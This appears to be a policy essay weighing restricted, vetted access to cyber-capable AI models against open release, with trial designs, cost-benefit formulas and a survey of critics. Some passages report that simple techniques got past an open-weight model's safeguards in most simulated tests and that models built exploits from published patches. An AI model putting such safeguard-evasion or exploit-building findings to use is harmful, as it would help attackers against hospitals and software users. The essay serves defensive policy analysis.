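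OpenAI's most concrete result is the dozens of patches that maintainers accepted through Patch the Planet. Trail of Bits' engineers did the searching and checking, so the result shows what a small expert team can do with a permissive model. An ordinary member of Daybreak would probably do worse.

Defenders can do a lot with a model that anyone can buy. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, which then ran on Opus 4.7, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November, though the customers had the advantage of fixing their own code.

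### What a comparison group would look like

In October, Anthropic said of Glasswing, "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". To measure any reduction, someone would have to compare the program's results with an estimate of what would have happened without it. Mozilla would have looked for flaws in Firefox anyway, and the finalists in DARPA's contest patched most of the planted flaws with models that anyone could buy.

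Comparing the same companies before and after April would not be enough. Epoch AI, a research group, examined a spike in publicly disclosed vulnerabilities at 21 large software makers and projects. It attributes at least some of the increase to easier discovery but says there may be other causes. At least seven of the 21, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, were named as Glasswing partners at launch. A researcher could compare their increase with that of the others, but Anthropic didn't name most of Glasswing's members, so some of the others may also have had access to Mythos.

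A randomized trial would avoid this problem. Anthropic can't admit every eligible open-source project at once, so it could choose the order by lottery and compare three groups:

- projects that receive a restricted model, credits and help from an engineer;
- projects that receive the best public model with its usual safeguards, and the same credits and help;
- projects still waiting for any help.

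Comparing the first two groups would show what the restricted model adds, and comparing the second and third would show how much money and help achieve on their own. Reviewers who didn't know which group a project belonged to would check the findings and rate their severity. Afterwards, they would also search each project for remaining serious flaws, since a project could report many repairs and still miss the worst problem.

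The researchers would need to choose an outcome common enough to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference by the usual 5% standard, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

members, where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the shares of each group that have the outcome. Suppose 10% of hospitals suffer a serious break-in each year and access to a restricted model would cut this to 7%. A trial would need about 1,350 hospitals in each group, many times the number of organizations in Glasswing. Patches to shared software would also protect the hospitals without access, which would make the difference even harder to detect.

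Repairs are much easier to study. If 40% of projects with a public model and 60% with a restricted one fixed all their serious flaws within 90 days, 94 projects in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The three groups would need 282 projects in total, fewer than half of the 680 to which Anthropic has already reported flaws.

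## Does vetted access favor defenders?

Nobody has run such a trial, so the case for vetted access still depends on an argument about who gains more from it. The goal is differential access, which means shaping who gets AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, trace the term to their 2025 report and divide the work into managing access, to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, and promoting access, to get useful ones to defenders.

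A restricted model favors defenders if four things are true:

1. Attackers can't get the same capability elsewhere for some useful time.
2. Vetting keeps most attackers out.
3. Approved defenders turn their access into fixes.
4. The restriction prevents more harm than it does to the defenders it excludes.

The argument fails if any one of its premises is badly wrong. For example, even a long head start does little to help defenders if nobody uses it to fix anything.

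### How long attackers have to wait

In June, Anthropic estimated that many companies would match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or December 2026 at the earliest. The Chinese company Z.ai matched it sooner with GLM-5.3, which it announced on August 14. Z.ai published the model's weights about two weeks later, less than five months after Mythos Preview's launch.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that comparable models "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic had predicted that many companies would have such models, and GLM-5.3 comes from only one, but a single model is enough for an attacker.

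Other measurements also suggest that closed models lead open-weight ones by about half a year. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. That estimate used GLM-5.2, released in June. CAISI, the US government's testing center, also found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to a Claude model from February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that estimate for the newer GLM-5.3.

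GLM-5.3 is closer to the leading models on some tasks than on others. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, level with Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026). But in tests by the security company Irregular, it completed only 3 of 13 multistage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model but still behind the leaders.

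The restricted models have improved too. By the time GLM-5.3 could do much of what Mythos Preview could, approved defenders were about to get the stronger Mythos 5.2. If the gap stays at around six months, each new restricted model will give defenders that long to look for flaws before attackers can find them, though defenders will have to keep searching with every release.

### What AISLE's cheap models found

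AISLE, a startup that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, argued in April that attackers could already use cheap models to find some flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed eight such models, most of them open-weight, the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD.

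The models did worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on how the code compares very large numbers. Only one of the eight identified the whole problem, and another labeled the code robust. They also had trouble recognizing safe code. Fort gave several of them the repaired FreeBSD function three times each. Three models reported a flaw every time, and only one labeled the code safe every time.

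Fort had given each model the right function and some background on it, sometimes with hints about what to consider. That is much easier than searching a whole codebase, mainly because of false alarms. If a share *q* of files contains a flaw, the model spots a flaw with probability *s*, and it wrongly reports one in a clean file with probability *f*, then the share of its reports that are real is

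$$R = \frac{qs}{qs + (1-q)f}$$

FreeBSD's core has about 35,000 files. Suppose ten contain a serious flaw, and a model detects 90% of the flaws but also wrongly flags 5% of the clean files. It would report 9 real flaws and about 1,750 false ones, so only about one report in 195 would be real. If someone has already picked out a flawed function and the model examines only that, every report is real, no matter how often the model would flag clean code. Some flaws also involve several files, so a model that isn't told where to look has to work out which files to read together.

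Fort tried to answer this objection with a simple scanner, described in *System Over Model*. A very cheap OpenAI model read every file in FreeBSD's core, and further rounds of checking removed weak findings, leaving hundreds. Fort's team closely reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising and found several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. All the experiments cost under $100. In a separate test, six models examined the file containing Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw without a hint about which function contained it, and five found it in at least two of three tries.

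This is good evidence that cheap models can find some old flaws without being told where to look. However, Fort expects the scanner to miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE has found by other means, and neither experiment tested whether the models could build a working exploit. In the FreeBSD case, the attack was too large to fit in one message, so Mythos Preview split it across 15. None of the cheap models proposed that, though some suggested alternatives that nobody tested.

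R Street, a free-market think tank, cites AISLE's first result as evidence that attackers' parity with the leading models is "no longer theoretical". In April, attackers had parity only in finding some of the simpler flaws. GLM-5.3 has since brought them much closer to parity in building exploits.

### How many attackers vetting stops

Jaya Baloo opposes restrictions on cyber-capable models, but she explains their appeal in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*. Skilled government hackers already have advanced abilities, so keeping a model from them changes little. The larger worry is that a model can give novices years' worth of expertise. Access controls won't stop the most determined novices, but they can make attacks more expensive and slow the spread of new techniques.

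In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security practitioner Joshua Saxe says he thinks logging already helps deter criminals from using closed models, because it could reveal their methods and targets to the company that runs the model. They can instead run GLM-5.2 on eight high-end AI chips without being monitored. Saxe therefore considers it backwards to keep defenders away from Mythos, one of the most closely watched models in the world.

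But logs don't deter everyone. Saxe himself cites Anthropic's reports of criminals and spies who used Claude for hacking despite the logging. Logs are also more useful if vetting has established who owns the account.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that restricting a model also makes it more attractive to steal. The model's security then depends on the developer, the developer's contractors and every approved organization. Hobbyists gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor, for example.

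Vetting probably stops most unskilled criminals from using a restricted model directly, but it does much less to stop a government or a well-funded gang. Unskilled criminals are also the most likely to switch to a free model once one is good enough.

### Turning access into fixes

Anthropic said in June that many of Glasswing's partners use Mythos to write patches and check new code before release. Mozilla's hundreds of Firefox fixes suggest that a well-staffed organization can repair flaws about as fast as it finds them. Open-source maintainers have had much less success. In early November, two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nearly nine in ten of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them had no known patch.

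Ee and Kraprayoon argue that a head start for defenders is wasted without three other kinds of work, none of which a developer does just by approving an account.

Triage, in their sense, means deciding which defenders to help first. One approach starts with companies that already protect many others, such as cloud providers. Another starts with sectors where an attack would do the most damage, such as power and water. They want a narrower list than the US government's definition of critical infrastructure, which includes shopping malls.

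**Translation** means turning a model into a tool that a particular organization can use. A hospital needs software tested on hospital equipment, because a bad automatic fix could turn off a device a patient depends on. ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped fund DARPA's contest, is spending more than $40 million on such tools, and one team is building simulated hospitals to test them in.

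**Distribution** means getting the tools installed. Ee and Kraprayoon propose sending engineers to work inside organizations that can't hire their own. They doubt the market will do this on its own, because small utilities and hospitals are fragmented customers with little money.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that hospitals often can't install every patch because their systems run all day, so they need help choosing which flaws matter and guarding against the rest in other ways. Cost is another obstacle. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, though its price per token has since fallen by about two-thirds.

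A five-month head start may be too short to protect the hospital's records software. Suppose the supplier gets a restricted model and finds a flaw after two months. It releases a patch a month later, and the hospital takes another three months to test the patch and schedule the downtime. That adds up to six months, so attackers who get an equal model after five have a month to find the flaw before the hospital installs the patch.

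Attackers may not need to find a vulnerability themselves, because a published patch indicates what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of research. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. The same method failed against Chrome despite similar spending.

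In the hospital's case, the dangerous period could therefore begin in month three, when the supplier publishes the patch, and last three months instead of one. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, which helps with browsers, but a hospital can't restart its records server that often without planning.

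None of this means that defenders should leave flaws alone, since attackers may find them anyway.

### What excluded defenders lose

A hospital without direct access can still install its suppliers' patches, use a public model, and buy a security product that runs a restricted model in the background. Supporters of vetting can reasonably argue that these options give the hospital most of the benefit of direct access, but Saxe and Baloo think it loses much more than supporters suggest.

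Saxe writes in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that defenders were losing long before AI. Throughout his career, penetration testers reached their goals alarmingly often because every organization has a backlog of known problems. He argues that attackers aren't short of unknown flaws either, since if they had been, AI should by now have caused an obvious surge in break-ins. He concludes that more flaws would help attackers only a little, while agents that fix problems could help defenders enormously.

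Saxe expects progress on those agents to come from company engineers, students and hobbyists experimenting with the best models. He compares the restrictions to the fights over encryption exports in the 1990s and to fears about Metasploit, a widely available toolkit for testing exploits. In his view, openness proved right both times. He says he would support locking down a model if the evidence ever justified it.

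The comparison with Metasploit is weaker than it looks, because Metasploit takes skill to use and a model can supply much of that skill. The absence of a surge is better evidence, though the surge may only have been delayed.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from earlier in the autumn that releasing Mythos's weights in April would have been "more or less fine". He had reasoned that little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by the argument but says he is nervous about it. The disclosures alone are weak evidence that he was wrong, because their number also rises when defenders find and fix more vulnerabilities.

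Baloo emphasizes that restricting access can hurt small organizations more than large ones. Security teams are short of time, staff and money, and attackers don't have to wait for procurement approval. A large bank that can't get a model can hire more people, but a small hospital may have no other way to make up for a staff shortage. She suggests borrowing the reasoning of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. The government bases that decision on whether society gains more than it loses, not on whether the flaw is dangerous.

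Baloo is the chief operating officer and security chief of AISLE, whose products compete with security tools built on restricted models. AISLE promotes its own system by saying that defenders don't need expensive models to find flaws. That claim is hard to reconcile with her argument, because if cheap models are nearly as good, a hospital without Mythos loses little. Her point about blocks on the ordinary models that small teams already use is stronger, because those blocks can interrupt a defender's work whether or not Mythos is any better.

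The two sides of this premise can be compared directly. Vetting comes out ahead when

$$n(d_r - d_f) > m(b_f - b_r)$$

The left side is the number of break-ins that vetting prevents by keeping out *n* gangs, as in the earlier example. On the right, *m* is the number of excluded organizations, *b*<sub>f</sub> is each one's yearly risk of a break-in with freely available models, and *b*<sub>r</sub> is its yearly risk with the restricted model.

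In the earlier example, vetting prevented 72 break-ins a year. If it also excludes 2,000 hospitals that could each have cut their risk from 10% to 7%, it causes 60, for a net reduction of 12. If it excluded more than 2,400, it would cause more break-ins than it prevents. If a free model gives both attackers and excluded hospitals half the benefit of the restricted one, vetting prevents 36 break-ins and causes 30. The net reduction is then only 6 a year, and the staff time spent on applications might matter more.

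Admitting more honest applicants therefore improves the case for vetting as much as catching more criminals does. If the program approves 1,000 of those 2,000 hospitals, the harm in the original example falls from 60 break-ins to 30.

#### Concentrated power

The inequality leaves out a harm unrelated to break-ins. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, warns that restricted access lets a few companies and US agencies decide who can use the best models. It also argues that the focus on keeping criminals out diverts money and attention from making systems more resilient, at a time when the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

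The worry about power has good support, since one government letter in June cut off defenders abroad who had done nothing wrong. The worry about money is less convincing, because nothing suggests that CISA would have a larger budget if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. It mainly objects to making such restrictions permanent.

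### Three ways to release a model

People who disagree about vetted access often disagree about facts that somebody could check:

| Policy | What it assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow invitation, as in the original Glasswing | A few organizations maintain the most important code, and their fixes reach everyone before attackers catch up | Many serious flaws remain open when attackers get a model that can find them |
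| Broad verification, as in Daybreak | Checks exclude most criminals, and thousands of ordinary teams can use the model well | Approved accounts misuse it as often as public ones, or approved teams fix no more than similar teams with public models |
| General release | Stronger models help defenders at least as much as attackers | Break-ins that rely on AI-built exploits rise after a release, even among organizations using the same model |

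The backlog of unpatched open-source flaws is already some reason not to limit access to a small invited group. How strong a reason depends on whether GLM-5.3 could find those flaws without help. *Will It Mythos?* (I've done some things, 2026), a developer's blog post, describes a small benchmark that takes nine bugs Mythos found, checks that another model can recognize each one when pointed at it, and then has models search for them without being told where to look. Anthropic could run the same test on its thousands of unpatched findings to learn which ones to fix first.

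To show whether broad verification favors defenders, the companies would need to publish how often they catch misuse among approved accounts and among public accounts, which neither has done. Even a low rate among approved accounts would be hard to interpret, because a criminal who gets approved may be better at looking normal.

R Street argues for general release using the example of a bank. If the bank and an attacker have the same model, the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code and permanently fix the flaws it finds. This argument applies to organizations that write their own software. A hospital that buys most of its software may have no more access to the code than an attacker does, and it has to wait for the vendor to patch flaws.

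GLM-5.3 is the closest thing to a test of general release. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai presented it as a challenge to restricted access, arguing that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced tools too. If investigators trace many break-ins over the coming months to exploits built by GLM-5.3, that would be the kind of evidence Saxe and Lambert say would change their minds. People who expected an open-weight model like Mythos to cause a disaster should likewise revise their view if investigators find few such break-ins.

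Even Z.ai, which let anyone download its model's weights, started with vetted access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security partners evaluated the model for two weeks before the weights were released. Maintainers took about that long, on average, to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. A flaw that the partners reported on the first day might just have had a patch by the release, but few hospitals would have installed it by then.
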